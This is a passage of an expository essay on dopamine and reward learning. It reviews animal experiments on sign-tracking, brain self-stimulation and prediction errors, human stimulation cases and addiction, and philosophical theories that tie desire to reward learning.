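The salt experiment is therefore strong evidence against stored values as the only source of wanting, but not against reinforcement learning in general. It also shows that what triggers the reward signal is harder to specify, because salt alone does not trigger it. An experimenter who had tested only well-fed rats would have classed salt as a punishment.

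### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Rats also differ in what attracts them when they have learned the same thing. Suppose that a lever comes out of the wall for eight seconds and food then drops into a tray some distance away, whatever the rat does. Some rats, known as *sign-trackers*, run to the lever and gnaw it until the food arrives. Others, known as *goal-trackers*, go straight to the tray and wait. (The "goal" in this name is just the place where the food comes.)

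*A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011) compared two lines of rats, one bred for high activity in new surroundings and the other for low activity. The high-activity rats consistently became sign-trackers and the low-activity rats became goal-trackers. Both learned at the same rate, so the lever apparently predicted food equally well for both. But the lever attracted the sign-trackers more, and they worked harder in a later test where poking their noses into a hole made it appear briefly, without food.

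The team measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens over six days of training. In sign-trackers, the response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank, which fits the prediction-error theory. In goal-trackers, the response to the lever did not grow, and the food kept producing a response even though the rats clearly expected it. Each group had only five rats, but the team found the same difference in rats that had not been selectively bred.

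They then trained rats for seven sessions on flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. Both kinds of rat responded less on the drug. In an eighth session without it, the sign-trackers still did not approach the lever the way undrugged sign-trackers did. The goal-trackers went to the tray as reliably as rats that had never had the drug, so they must have learned about the lever while their dopamine receptors were blocked.

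If dopamine carried the error signal for all learning about cues, neither result should have occurred. The goal-trackers' prediction errors may have occurred somewhere other than the nucleus accumbens. That would explain the recordings, but it would explain the drug result less easily, because the drug reached the whole brain.

A better defense of the theory is that the two kinds of rat rely on different kinds of learning. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, describe models in which sign-trackers mainly store values for cues and update them with dopamine errors. Goal-trackers mainly learn which events follow which, so their errors concern which event comes next, not how much reward it brings. On this account, the prediction error is real and also makes the lever attractive, but the theory describes only one kind of learning.

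This compromise does not fit all the evidence. Heck and colleagues report that sign-trackers keep approaching the lever when the food becomes less palatable or stops coming, whereas goal-trackers adjust more readily. This would be expected if the lever's attraction came from a stored value. Yet in the salt experiment the attraction changed at once, and equally in rats that earlier tests had classed as sign-trackers and as goal-trackers. It isn't obvious why a cue's pull should adjust immediately to the body's need for salt but slowly to a fall in food quality.

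### Whether dopamine bursts cause action

Destroying dopamine neurons or injecting amphetamine changes dopamine levels for much longer than a natural burst does. The effects of the bursts themselves are harder to determine. A burst at a cue could make the animal act immediately or change what it does the next time the cue appears.

Long and Masmanidis (2025), in *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, argue that dopamine bursts are mainly for learning. They accept that dopamine can affect movement within a second, but think the effect is small at natural levels. Their best evidence comes from Coddington and Dudman, who measured how strongly mice's dopamine neurons responded to a natural reward and then stimulated the neurons to the same degree. The mice learned to prefer the place where they received this stimulation, but it did not make them move. Stimulation made them move only when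 it was about five times stronger, and only in one of the two areas tested. Long, Masmanidis and colleagues found a similar threshold in the striatum, where neurons changed their firing quickly and strongly only when dopamine release exceeded three to four times the natural level.

Lee, Claar and colleagues (2020), in *Temporally restricted dopaminergic control of reward-conditioned movements*, compared dopamine's roles in learning and in driving movement in the same task. Their mice licked in anticipation when a cue predicted a reward. Silencing dopamine neurons just after the reward, when the mice could learn from it, reduced this licking far more than silencing them before the reward, when the licking began. Silencing part of the motor cortex had the opposite result, which suggests that the test can detect an area that directly drives movement.

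This is consistent with the results from the starving rats, which had almost no dopamine for days. An animal might need a steady background level of dopamine to pursue anything, even if brief bursts do little to start a movement. Long and Masmanidis also point out that prolonged dopamine loss reorganizes connections in the striatum, which could explain some of what such rats stop doing.

They concede that overstimulation cannot explain why silencing dopamine neurons sometimes changes movement. A small group of dopamine neurons might specialize in movement, and experiments that affect thousands of neurons at once could miss it. They also concede that a surprising drop of water may be a poor standard for natural dopamine release, since drugs and very striking or unpleasant events might release more.

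*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion, partly from the same data. It reanalyzes experiments in which mice smelled an odor and then received water. Even after the mice had learned the task, their dopamine response to the odor varied from trial to trial, and they licked more on trials when it was larger. In one group of 14 mice, the correlation between dopamine response and licking averaged 0.33.

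This correlation could have other explanations. A mouse might smell the odor better on some trials, or be more alert. Hennig and colleagues found in simulations that noise in the sense of smell could produce a similar but weaker correlation, so they also looked at spontaneous dopamine peaks between trials, when there was no odor. Licking increased in the quarter of a second after a peak, and increased more after larger peaks. However, the effect was no longer significant in mice that were getting extra water after a second odor, so a peak does not always lead to licking.

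The most direct evidence comes from another part of Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which they silenced dopamine neurons during the cue on a random half of the trials. The mice licked less on those trials. Suppose the cue has a learned value of 0.7 and produces an error of 0.6, which silencing the neurons reduces to 0.3. The learned value is still 0.7, so if it alone determined licking, the mice would lick equally on both kinds of trial. A model in which the error also drives licking predicts the difference.

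Hennig and colleagues know of no other experiment of this kind that manipulated dopamine on random trials, so the case depends heavily on one result. That result is still fairly convincing, because neither slow learning nor ordinary changes in alertness can explain it. The two sides now disagree mainly about the size of the effect. Long and Masmanidis, who count the work of Lee and colleagues as support, describe the effect of silencing the neurons before the reward as modest in one area and not significant in another.

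Even a modest effect would make it harder to measure what an animal values from its behavior. In the experiment with unannounced extra water, for example, the mice may have valued the water that followed the odor as much as before, and licked less only because the odor was less of an improvement.

### Wanting a drug without liking it or choosing it

In everyday speech, wanting something usually involves thinking it would be good in some way, but incentive salience does not require this. Addiction is the clearest human example of wanting without this belief, though many addicted people do enjoy their drugs.

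Holton and Berridge describe people who relapse while seeing the drug as nasty, damaging and worthless. They do not expect to enjoy it, and they are not necessarily trying to avoid withdrawal, since people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and cocaine is highly addictive although its withdrawal symptoms are fairly mild. People who have gone through withdrawal are much more likely to take the drug than people who never used it, and cues from their earlier drug use typically set off the relapse. If addiction were an ordinary choice based on bad information or impatience, they should be the least likely to start again, because they know what addiction is like and have already gone through the difficulty of stopping.

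In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson attribute addiction to an excessive growth of wanting. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact, especially to cues for the drug, and this change can last long after drug use stops. Liking need not grow with wanting and may even decline.

A rival explanation is based on learning. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so each dose could register as better than expected, whatever it felt like. The brain would then greatly overestimate the pleasure to come. On this view, the addicted person still wants pleasure and is mistaken about where to find it. Holton and Berridge reply that the desire is for the drug itself and does not depend on any belief about pleasure. It is hard to decide between these views from what addicted people say, because someone could sincerely expect no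 pleasure while some part of the brain predicted plenty. The experiments on rats are more helpful, because Wyvell's rats wanted sugar more only while the sound was on, and the salt lever attracted rats that had never had a good experience of what it predicted.

Holton and Berridge also distinguish addictive desires from ordinary ones by how they lead to action. People weigh an ordinary desire, such as wanting to see the Pyramids, against other desires before deciding what to do. An addictive desire works more like an intention, which leads directly to action unless something stops it. People can often stop it, at least for a while. Smokers wait until the end of a flight, and addicted airline pilots who will lose their jobs if they fail a random drug test are remarkably good at quitting.

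### Which state is a goal

Liking is a poor candidate for a goal, because the rats without dopamine liked sugar as much as ever but did nothing to get it. Learning does not seem to be enough either, since sign-trackers and goal-trackers learned the same prediction but went to different places.

Incentive salience is more plausible because it leads to pursuit, but it can make an animal pursue odd things. A sign-tracker gnaws a metal lever that it cannot eat, and the gnawing does nothing to bring the food. This could be a reflex aimed at the wrong object, but the rats in Flagel's experiment learned a new action, poking their noses into a hole, just to make the lever appear. If finding a new way to get a result shows that the result is a goal, then seeing or reaching the lever had to some extent become a goal for the rats, alongside food.

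In people, the word "goal" fits a considered desire better than a craving. Someone who has decided to give up heroin, avoids the places where they used to buy it, and arranges treatment has the goal of stopping. Their craving explains why they sometimes fail, and we have to account for it to predict their behavior, but it seems misleading to call heroin their real goal just because they occasionally give in. Whether the craving should count as a goal too depends on whether a goal has to be something the person would endorse, and we cannot settle that from the experiments.

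Rats probably don't have considered desires in this sense, but they can act on what they know about an outcome and its worth. This ability, too, can be separated from incentive salience. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, rats that suddenly lacked salt often failed to perform actions that had previously earned it until they tasted it again. A rat may therefore be drawn to a cue for salt before it will work for it. Two observers who each saw only one of these tests would probably disagree about whether the rat wanted salt.

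## Whether animals want the dopamine signal itself

A rat that works for salt or sugar might want the taste, the nourishment, or the signal that these trigger in its brain. One way to find out is to provide the signal alone. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats kept pressing a bar that only sent a weak electric current into their brains. People often infer from this that animals work for the signal itself, and that food is just the usual way of getting it.

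### Pressing for current

Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that the discovery was partly an accident. Olds was inexperienced at surgery and put his first electrode in the wrong part of the brain. He let the rat wander on a table top and switched on the current when it was in a particular spot, and the rat kept going back there. When he chose a different spot, the rat came to prefer that one. Psychologists at the time used "reinforcement" to mean reward and "reward" to mean pleasure, so a finding about repeated behavior soon became known as the discovery of pleasure in the brain.

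*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes rats that pressed a pedal for electrical stimulation of the brain, as often as 7,000 times an hour when the electrode was in the best place. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. To get more stimulation, rats also crossed a grid that gave their feet stronger shocks than hungry rats would bear for food.

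HedWeb's *James Olds* quotes an early account of a hungry rat in a T-shaped maze with food in both arms. Electrical current to its brain came on halfway down one arm, and the rat always stopped there instead of going on to the food. AI researchers call this kind of behavior *wireheading*, which means obtaining the reward signal without whatever normally triggers it.

A rat might press for several reasons, though. The current might strengthen whatever the rat has just done, so that the rat presses out of habit, expecting nothing from it. It might make the pedal attractive, as the metal lever was to sign-trackers. Or the rat might remember what pressing leads to and press to get it. The rat pursues the signal as an outcome only in this last case.

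Olds worried that the small box produced some sort of compulsion, so he also tested rats in a maze with the pedal at the end. On the first run of each day, the rats had received no current since the day before, but their average time fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, 30 and then 12 seconds. The rats therefore did not need recent current to run the maze. But the turns could have become habits, or the end of the maze could have become attractive, so the result doesn't show which of the three explanations is right.

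### Whether the current works through dopamine

An electrode stimulates whatever is near its tip, and the thin axons of dopamine neurons respond poorly to electric current. For decades, the usual explanation of the reward was that the current excites other neurons, which then excite the dopamine neurons. On this view, dopamine neurons are a necessary stage in producing the reward.

Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*, challenge this explanation. Their rats held down a lever to earn light that stimulated dopamine neurons. The team varied the strength of the stimulation and how long the rats had to hold the lever, then gave the rats a drug that blocks dopamine reuptake. The drug changed both how much work the rats would do and how strong the stimulation had to be. In an earlier study with electrical stimulation, the same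 drug had changed only how much work rats would do.

This difference is informative because the rewarding effect of stimulation levels off as stimulation gets stronger. A drug that amplifies the signal before it levels off makes weak stimulation more effective, while one that amplifies it afterwards makes all stimulation worth more work to the rat without changing the strength needed for half the maximum effect. If the reward from an electrode always passed through the dopamine neurons, it would be hard to explain why the drug acted at different stages in the two cases. Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues propose instead that dopamine neurons and other neurons carry reward along parallel routes that join later.

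This argument is not conclusive, because it relies on a mathematical model and a comparison between separate studies. Dopamine does play some role, since high doses of drugs that block it stop rats from working for electrical stimulation. But the early experiments alone cannot show that the rats were working for dopamine.

Stimulation with light avoids this problem. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, gave eight mice a lever that produced five seconds of stimulation in one of the two main clusters of dopamine neurons. The mice were not hungry and had no other reward, but they learned to press it. In smaller groups of these mice, the team then changed what pressing did:

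- When a stimulation cost three or five presses instead of one, the mice pressed more and earned about as many stimulations as before.
- When the other lever became the active one, they switched.
- When the stimulation stopped, they gave up almost at once, faster than animals usually do with food.
- When the stimulation lasted as long as they held the lever down, they held it for less and less time.

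The last result is odd if the stimulation feels good. Rossi and colleagues think it rules out immediate pleasure, although the mice might have enjoyed a later effect or the moment when the stimulation ended. The other results make it unlikely that the pressing was a stubborn habit. However, the mice experienced the new consequences of pressing in all these tests, so they could have adjusted by trial and error without thinking of the stimulation. A more decisive test would have to give them no feedback.

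### Twenty pulses a second or fifty

*Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* is such a test for ordinary rewards. Suppose a rat learns that a click means sugar and a hiss means grain. Separately, with no sounds, it learns that the left lever gives sugar and the right lever gives grain. The experimenter then plays the click with both levers available but gives no food. The rat typically presses the left lever more. It has never heard the click while pressing that lever, so the connection must be that both lead to sugar. If the click only made the rat more eager in general, the rat would press both levers more.

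Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, used this test with stimulation as one of the two rewards. Six rats received 20 pulses of light per second, close to the rate at which dopamine neurons fire in response to an unexpected reward. Five received 50 pulses per second, which is faster than the natural rate but common in self-stimulation experiments. In both groups the stimulation lasted one second, longer than a natural burst.

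The rats first learned that one sound meant sugar pellets and another meant stimulation. They then learned to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation. At first every press earned a reward, but later a reward took an average of five presses, and then ten. Finally, the rats heard the sounds with both levers present, but pressing them earned no rewards.

| | 20 pulses per second (6 rats) | 50 pulses per second (5 rats) |
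|---|---|---|
| One press per reward | Worked for food and stimulation | Worked for food and stimulation |
| Five to ten presses per reward | Worked well only for food | Worked well for both |
| Sound that meant food | Pressed the food lever more | Pressed the food lever more |
| Sound that meant stimulation | No significant increase on either lever | Pressed the stimulation lever more |

The rats in the 50-pulse group had apparently learned to expect the stimulation as a particular outcome, separate from food. The sound for stimulation increased pressing on one lever, and the sound for food increased pressing on the other. Neither a habit of pressing nor the attraction of the levers would explain this difference, since both levers were present throughout the test.

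The rats in the 20-pulse group showed no sign of this. Yet they poked their noses into a hole many times for the same stimulation when every poke earned it, so a high rate of responding is poor evidence that an animal is pursuing an outcome.

Reinforcement alone might produce this pattern. Suppose each stimulation forces the prediction error to be 1, whatever the rat expects. If every press delivers stimulation, nothing corrects the value of pressing, so it keeps rising. If only one press in ten does, the other nine produce ordinary negative errors, and the value, V, settles where 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 × V, or about 0.11. So a rat could press frenziedly when every press delivers stimulation and weakly when more presses are required, without representing the stimulation at all. But if one press in ten delivered food worth 1, the value of pressing would settle at a similar level, 0.1, and the rats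 continued to work for food. Either the stimulation produced a smaller error than the food did, or something besides a stored value kept them working for food, such as knowing that food was coming.

Millard and colleagues also checked that 20 pulses per second had some effect on learning. They used blocking, in which rats normally learn little about a cue added to one that already predicts food. Nine other rats first learned that two lights predicted two kinds of food. The team then added a new sound to each light and stimulated the dopamine neurons as one of the foods arrived. When the sounds were tested later, the rats spent more time at the food port during the one that had accompanied stimulation. They responded less to that sound after the team paired its food with illness, so they must have learned which food it predicted. The stimulation therefore helped the rats learn about food,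 although it was not a reward that rats would work hard for.

These groups are very small. Finding no significant transfer in six rats is weak evidence that there was none, especially since they had hardly been pressing the stimulation lever, which left little pressing for the sound to increase. However, Millard and colleagues got the same result in a new group, and the sound for food had a significantly larger effect than the sound for stimulation. The blocking result is less certain. Its p-value was 0.047 on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any difference will be in the expected direction. On a two-sided test it would be about 0.09.

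It is also debatable which frequency is closer to natural. In three rats, food released significantly more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens than stimulation at 20 pulses per second did, and the peak after food did not differ significantly from the peak at 50 pulses per second. Stimulation at 20 pulses per second may therefore match the firing of the neurons but release less dopamine than a real meal does. Perhaps a dopamine burst as strong as the one from food can become a reward, but an animal eating food has no occasion to treat the dopamine as a separate event.

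### Error or added worth

If stimulating dopamine neurons helps a rat learn about food, the stimulation might act as a prediction error or make the food seem better. Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*. In the usual blocking experiment, stimulation begins only when the new cue appears, so both explanations predict that the rat will learn about that cue. They also stimulated the neurons earlier, while the rats were learning about the first cue.

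Suppose food is worth 1, and stimulation adds 1. The rat learns to expect 2 from the first cue. When the second cue appears and the rat gets the same food and stimulation, the error is 2 − 2 = 0, so the rat should learn nothing about the second cue. But if stimulation sets the error directly to 1, the rat cannot learn to expect it. The error will be 1 again, so the rat should learn about the second cue.

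These rats did learn about the blocked cue, roughly as well as about an unblocked one. The three control groups did not, including one that received stimulation at other times (36 rats across the four groups). Another comparison also found no sign that stimulation made the food more valuable. *Dopamine and learning*, a commentary in Current Biology by Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), describes a new study, probably a later version of this one, as confirming that dopamine drives learning by signaling prediction errors.

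The two accounts are harder to separate than Usypchuk and colleagues suggest when they write that their data settle the issue. If the brain simply adds the stimulation to its own error, the total is 1 − V + 1, the same as for a reward of 2. The rat would come to expect 2, and its neurons would produce an error of −1 when food worth only 1 arrived, cancelling the stimulation. The two accounts make different predictions only if the stimulation completely overrides the natural error instead of adding to it. If it replaces only half of the natural error, the total is 0.5 × (1 − V) + 0.5, which still falls to zero when V reaches 2.

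So the experiment shows that the rats had not learned to cancel this stimulation, at least after the training they received. But in the mice that Campbell and colleagues trained, the dopamine response to predictable stimulation shrank a little. A signal behaves more like an ordinary reward if the brain can learn to expect it, and whether the brain can learn this may depend on how strong the stimulation is and how long it lasts.

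Animals' choices also don't easily separate the two accounts. A 2019 review, *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, describes an experiment where monkeys saw one image before juice and another before juice plus dopamine stimulation. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, they came to prefer the second image. This preference could mean that the stimulation added to the reward's worth, but the review attributes such effects to prediction errors, which would also have raised the image's value.

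### Working for the cue

An animal might also work for a sight or sound that accompanies the stimulation. In *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, Wolff and Saunders (2024) let rats poke their noses into a hole for one second of stimulation at 20 pulses per second. For some rats, a light and a tone came on with the stimulation. These rats learned faster and poked far more often than rats given stimulation alone. Rats given stimulation alone still poked more than control rats whose neurons did not respond to it, so the cue helped but wasn't necessary. But every poke earned stimulation, so the experiment doesn't show how hard the rats would have worked for it.

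In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) found a stronger dependence on the cue. Their mice turned a wheel left or right. One direction produced a tone 70% of the time and the other 10%, and the better direction changed without warning. After a tone, the mouse could lick a dry spout to get one second of dopamine stimulation.

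The mice learned to follow the better direction, but they sometimes heard the tone and did not lick to collect the stimulation. They skipped it more often in the sessions where they chose best. After a tone, they were about equally likely to repeat their choice whether or not they had collected the stimulation. The team fitted a learning model to the mice's choices, setting the value of the tone plus stimulation at 1, and estimated the value of the tone without stimulation at very close to 1.

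A mouse that skips the stimulation might not want it at that moment, so the team ran another test with different mice. The researchers delivered the stimulation immediately after the choice, with no need to lick, and compared sessions with and without the tone. The mice did much worse without the tone, although the stimulation and its timing were the same. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues conclude that dopamine made the tone valuable and that the mice then worked for the tone.

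This may not apply to every task. In *Dopamine builds and reveals reward-associated latent behavioral attractors*, mice in a round arena received half a second of stimulation when they reached any of three unmarked places. They could not get it twice in a row at the same place, so they had to keep moving. With practice they took shorter routes and ran faster, even though no light or tone marked the stimulation. But mice can recognize places, and these may have become attractive in the same way as the tone. Removing every cue is probably impossible, since even pressing a lever has a characteristic feel.

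If the cue account is right, the mice learned to pursue something the signal had made valuable. But the 50-pulse rats seemed to pursue the stimulation itself, because they distinguished it from food and chose the lever that produced it.

### People who stimulated themselves

People can describe what they are seeking, but in the best-known human cases the stimulation was not limited to dopamine neurons. In 1963, the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on two patients who could press buttons to stimulate different parts of their brains. One, who had narcolepsy, preferred the button for the septal region. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, and he sometimes pressed it frantically because he never reached one. The other, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that stimulated part of the thalamus, though it was not the one that gave him the most pleasure. It almost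 brought back a memory, and he kept pressing to try to recover it.

In 1972, Charles Moan and Heath described a young man who pressed a button as many as 1,500 times in three hours and protested when they disconnected him. The stimulation was part of a now notorious attempt to change his sexual orientation. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose thalamic electrode, implanted for chronic pain, also produced erotic sensations. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial, and tampered with the device to make it stronger. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back.

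These patients were few and unusual, and Heath was keen to find pleasure in the brain, which may have influenced his reports. Still, the cases suggest that people can press a button many times for different reasons, which an observer could not tell apart just by counting presses. The man who was trying to recover a memory wanted the stimulation only as a means. The woman with chronic pain seems to have craved the stimulation while also wanting, on reflection, to stop, like many people with addictions.

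### When a teaching signal becomes an outcome

A dopamine signal can change what an animal learns even if the animal learns nothing about the signal itself. This is the most natural reading of the blocking experiments, in which stimulation led rats to learn that a sound predicted food. It also fits the earlier finding that stimulation can lead animals to connect cues with later events without making the cues valuable. To pursue the signal as an outcome, an animal has to notice it as an event, learn what causes it, and use this knowledge to choose what to do. The 50-pulse rats passed a test of this kind, since a sound they had heard only before stimulation led them to press the lever that produced the stimulation.

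Strength probably explains part of the difference, as does the opportunity to learn. A natural dopamine burst usually comes with a taste, smell or sight, which an animal can recognize and seek much more easily than the burst itself. An electrode or optical fiber produces the burst without these sensations and makes it depend on a single action. Millard and colleagues suggest that addictive drugs may do something similar, so that people take them for a specific experience. Self-stimulation therefore shows that an animal can come to want a strong artificial signal after experiencing it, but not that a rat without an electrode works for food to get the signal.

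## Philosophical theories that tie desire to reward learning

The most popular philosophical theory of desire ties it to action. In the simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This would mean that people who stutter desire to stutter, so defenders usually say instead that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this view, a mouse wants a piece of cheese if it would go wherever it believed the cheese to be.

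The theory may still count too much as desire. Dennis Stampe imagines a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way. Warren Quinn's better-known example is a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He is certainly disposed to turn the radios on, but it seems odd to say that he wants them on. The theory may also leave out some desires, since people seem to want things that no action could bring about, such as never to have been born.

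Quinn's example persuades some philosophers that desiring something involves seeing some good in it. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their *Introduction* to *The Nature of Desire*, report a reply by Döring and Eker, who argue that if the man in the example did think it good for radios to be on, that opinion would be as puzzling as his behavior. They suggest that he lacks something else, such as a disposition to make long-term plans about radios. This reply keeps the link between desire and action, but it requires much more for desire than a tendency to act.

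### Desire as what counts as a reward

A few philosophers instead explain desire through learning. Fred Dretske proposed in 1988 that an animal's desires determine what will reinforce its behavior. Timothy Schroeder developed this into a full theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), which holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) builds a theory of moral motivation on the same idea. They write that to desire P intrinsically is "to constitute P as a reward" (quoted in Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, 2024).

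In the technical sense used here, a reward is anything that triggers reinforcement learning, whether or not anyone worked for it. Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner. He steps back to match his partner's approach, and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile is a reward, probably because it shows approval. In that case, Juan wants approval for its own sake, and wants the smile as an instance of it.

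On this theory, the mouse wants cheese, the trigger of its reward signal, because its brain is organized so that perceiving cheese contributes to that signal. It wants cheese even while asleep, because its brain is still organized that way. The man with the radios has no desire, because a bare disposition to turn them on produces no reward signal. Pober points out that one could change the example so that the man's reward system does respond to radios being on. The theory would then imply that he has a desire, although he still gets no pleasure from the radios and can't say why he turns them on.

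The theory might also seem to imply that a trained monkey wants the light that predicts juice, since its dopamine neurons respond to the light and not to the juice. Schroeder avoids this by requiring that the representation could keep producing reward signals without being associated with anything else. If juice stopped following the light, the response to the light should fade, so the monkey does not desire the light intrinsically.

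### The argument from a common cause

Nobody learns what desire is by learning about reinforcement, so the theory needs an argument. Schroeder treats desire as a natural kind, like water. People recognize water by its familiar properties, but chemists had to discover what it is. His argument has roughly three premises:

1. Desire is whatever actually causes the familiar effects of desire, such as action, pleasure and certain patterns of attention.
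2. In humans and many other animals, one brain system is the common cause of these effects.
3. That system is the reward learning system.

If all three are true, desires are states of the reward learning system, and their familiar effects are not essential to them.

On these theories, a creature could have desires even if, by its nature, it could not move or feel. It could want sunny days without enjoying them, minding the clouds, or being inclined to act. This seems absurd to many philosophers. A defender can reply that ice would seem an absurd kind of water to someone who had only ever seen the liquid. But this assumes that "desire", like "water", refers to whatever underlying thing scientists find in the familiar cases. It may work more like "chair", which applies to things because of what people can do with them. If every chair so far turned out to be made of the same wood, a plastic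 chair would still be a chair, and a plank of that wood would not. *What desires are, and are not* (2017) defends a view of this sort about desire, on which several criteria together are enough for a clear case, but none is necessary or sufficient by itself.

The first premise also poses a risk for Schroeder. Pober traces the method to Paul Griffiths, who applied it to emotions, concluded that they have at least two very different causes in the brain, and argued that scientists should stop using "emotion" as the name of a single kind. If the effects of desire turned out to have several causes, the same method would count against treating desire as a single kind.

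The best evidence for the second premise comes from failures of the dopamine system. People with Parkinson's disease lose motivation, much like the rats that ignored food after losing their dopamine. But the reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that this shows only that desires need the dopamine system to produce action. Some desires might still come from elsewhere, such as from judgments about what would be best. The reviewer thinks this would also help explain self-control, which researchers usually link to the prefrontal cortex.

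Carolyn Morillo agrees with Schroeder that dopamine release is the common cause, but she identifies it with pleasure, and so takes desires to be episodes of pleasure. The rats that still enjoyed sugar after losing almost all their dopamine are strong evidence against her view. They also weaken Schroeder's second premise, because something other than dopamine must have caused their pleasure. Schroeder says only that the reward system is the normal cause of pleasure. That may be enough for a natural kind, but it makes it less clear why desire should be this system rather than one of the other causes of pleasure and action.

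Even if there is a single common cause, it both teaches and motivates, and the third premise treats the teaching as essential. The reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that this seems plausible partly because "reward" has two senses. Ordinarily, a reward is something a person wants and knowingly works for, while psychologists use the word for whatever reinforces behavior. If these are the same, a theory of reinforcement will show what desire is, but stimulation experiments suggest that they can differ. Dopamine stimulation at 20 pulses a second helped rats learn about food, though the rats would hardly work for the stimulation itself. In mice, dopamine in the tail of the striatum reinforced choices without making anything attractive. Schroeder would need to say which teaching signals count as reward signals, preferably without appealing to desire.

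He also has to reclassify some ordinary desires. The desire for food comes and goes with appetite, so he treats it as a means of satisfying a permanent, unconscious desire to keep blood sugar and other bodily quantities at their proper levels. This explanation fits the rats that were suddenly attracted to the salt lever, since they could have wanted a healthy sodium level all along. The reviewer finds it much less convincing for a hungry child who reaches for a roll, and the child probably does just want the roll.

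### Expected and received reward

Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system, but thinks they chose the wrong states. The system represents both the reward an animal is receiving and the reward it expects. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with how the system responds to something when the animal gets it, while Pober identifies desire with the system's prediction that something will be rewarding.

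He introduces the difference with two examples. Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting, but she tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. Homer remembers loving a certain candy bar as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet.

On the original theory, Marge had wanted frog legs all along and Homer had not wanted the candy bar. Arpaly and Schroeder can soften the claim about Marge by saying that she had always wanted something more general, perhaps things that taste like chicken, and didn't know that frog legs were among them. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the candy and that Marge came to want frog legs only after trying them. The relevant expectation is not a belief. Homer's watering mouth is a sign of this expectation, which could persist even if he read a bad review of the candy.

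His main argument is about timing. A desire typically makes someone try to get something they do not yet have. Received reward changes only when they get it, while expected reward changes as soon as a cue appears. So the momentary state that moves a person to act must be a change in expected reward, and the lasting desire must be whatever produces such changes.

This shows that expectation is the more immediate cause of action. But received reward could still cause action indirectly, by training the expectations. The mouse now runs when it hears a sound because of how it responded to cheese after earlier runs. Arpaly and Schroeder could therefore say that a desire teaches an animal to pursue something, and that the expectation is what the animal has learned. The choice between the theories may depend on how directly a desire must cause the behavior it explains.

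On Pober's theory, the brain must also store more than a value. A monkey desires juice if its reward system responds to the light as a predictor of juice, and there must be a real association between the two. A single stored number for the light would not contain this association. If an animal had learned only such numbers, we could not use the theory to tell whether it wanted juice or apple. The mouse that runs to the empty corner still wants cheese on this theory, as long as its brain associates the corner with cheese.

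Arpaly and Schroeder rejected this alternative because predictions are true or false, whereas desires are not. They argue that beliefs should fit the world, but the world should fit our desires. Pober replies that this difference lies in what we should do with the two states. Someone can believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also want it to be, and both states represent the same sunny day. If it rains, the person should give up the belief but has no reason to give up the desire, and if they had a machine that controlled the weather, they should use it to make the day sunny. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, goes further, arguing that desires can be correct or incorrect because they represent how good or bad something is for survival and reproduction.

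### Whether addicted people want the drug less than it seems

The choice between expected and received reward also affects whom we should blame. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that people deserve blame for acting on bad desires, or from indifference to what is right. They compare a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine with one who does so to watch a football game. Most people would judge the first parent a little less harshly, although both seem to want something else more than they want to protect their children.

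Arpaly and Schroeder explain this by arguing that addiction inflates expected reward but not received reward. Suppose a drug brings a reward of 3, but the parent's reward system keeps predicting 9. On their theory, the parent's desire has a strength of 3 and the rest of the pull is a malfunction, so the parent deserves less blame than an unaddicted parent with a desire of 9. On Pober's theory, the addicted parent's desire has a strength of 9, so this excuse does not apply. Other excuses may apply, and Pober does not argue that addicted people deserve full blame.

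The excuse was already doubtful for other reasons. The reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* thinks a craving is what a strong, unsatisfied desire feels like, and so sees no reason to say the craving exceeds the desire. Arpaly and Schroeder also appeal to habit, but people can usually stop a mere tic once they notice it, and people don't excuse cruelty because it has become habitual.

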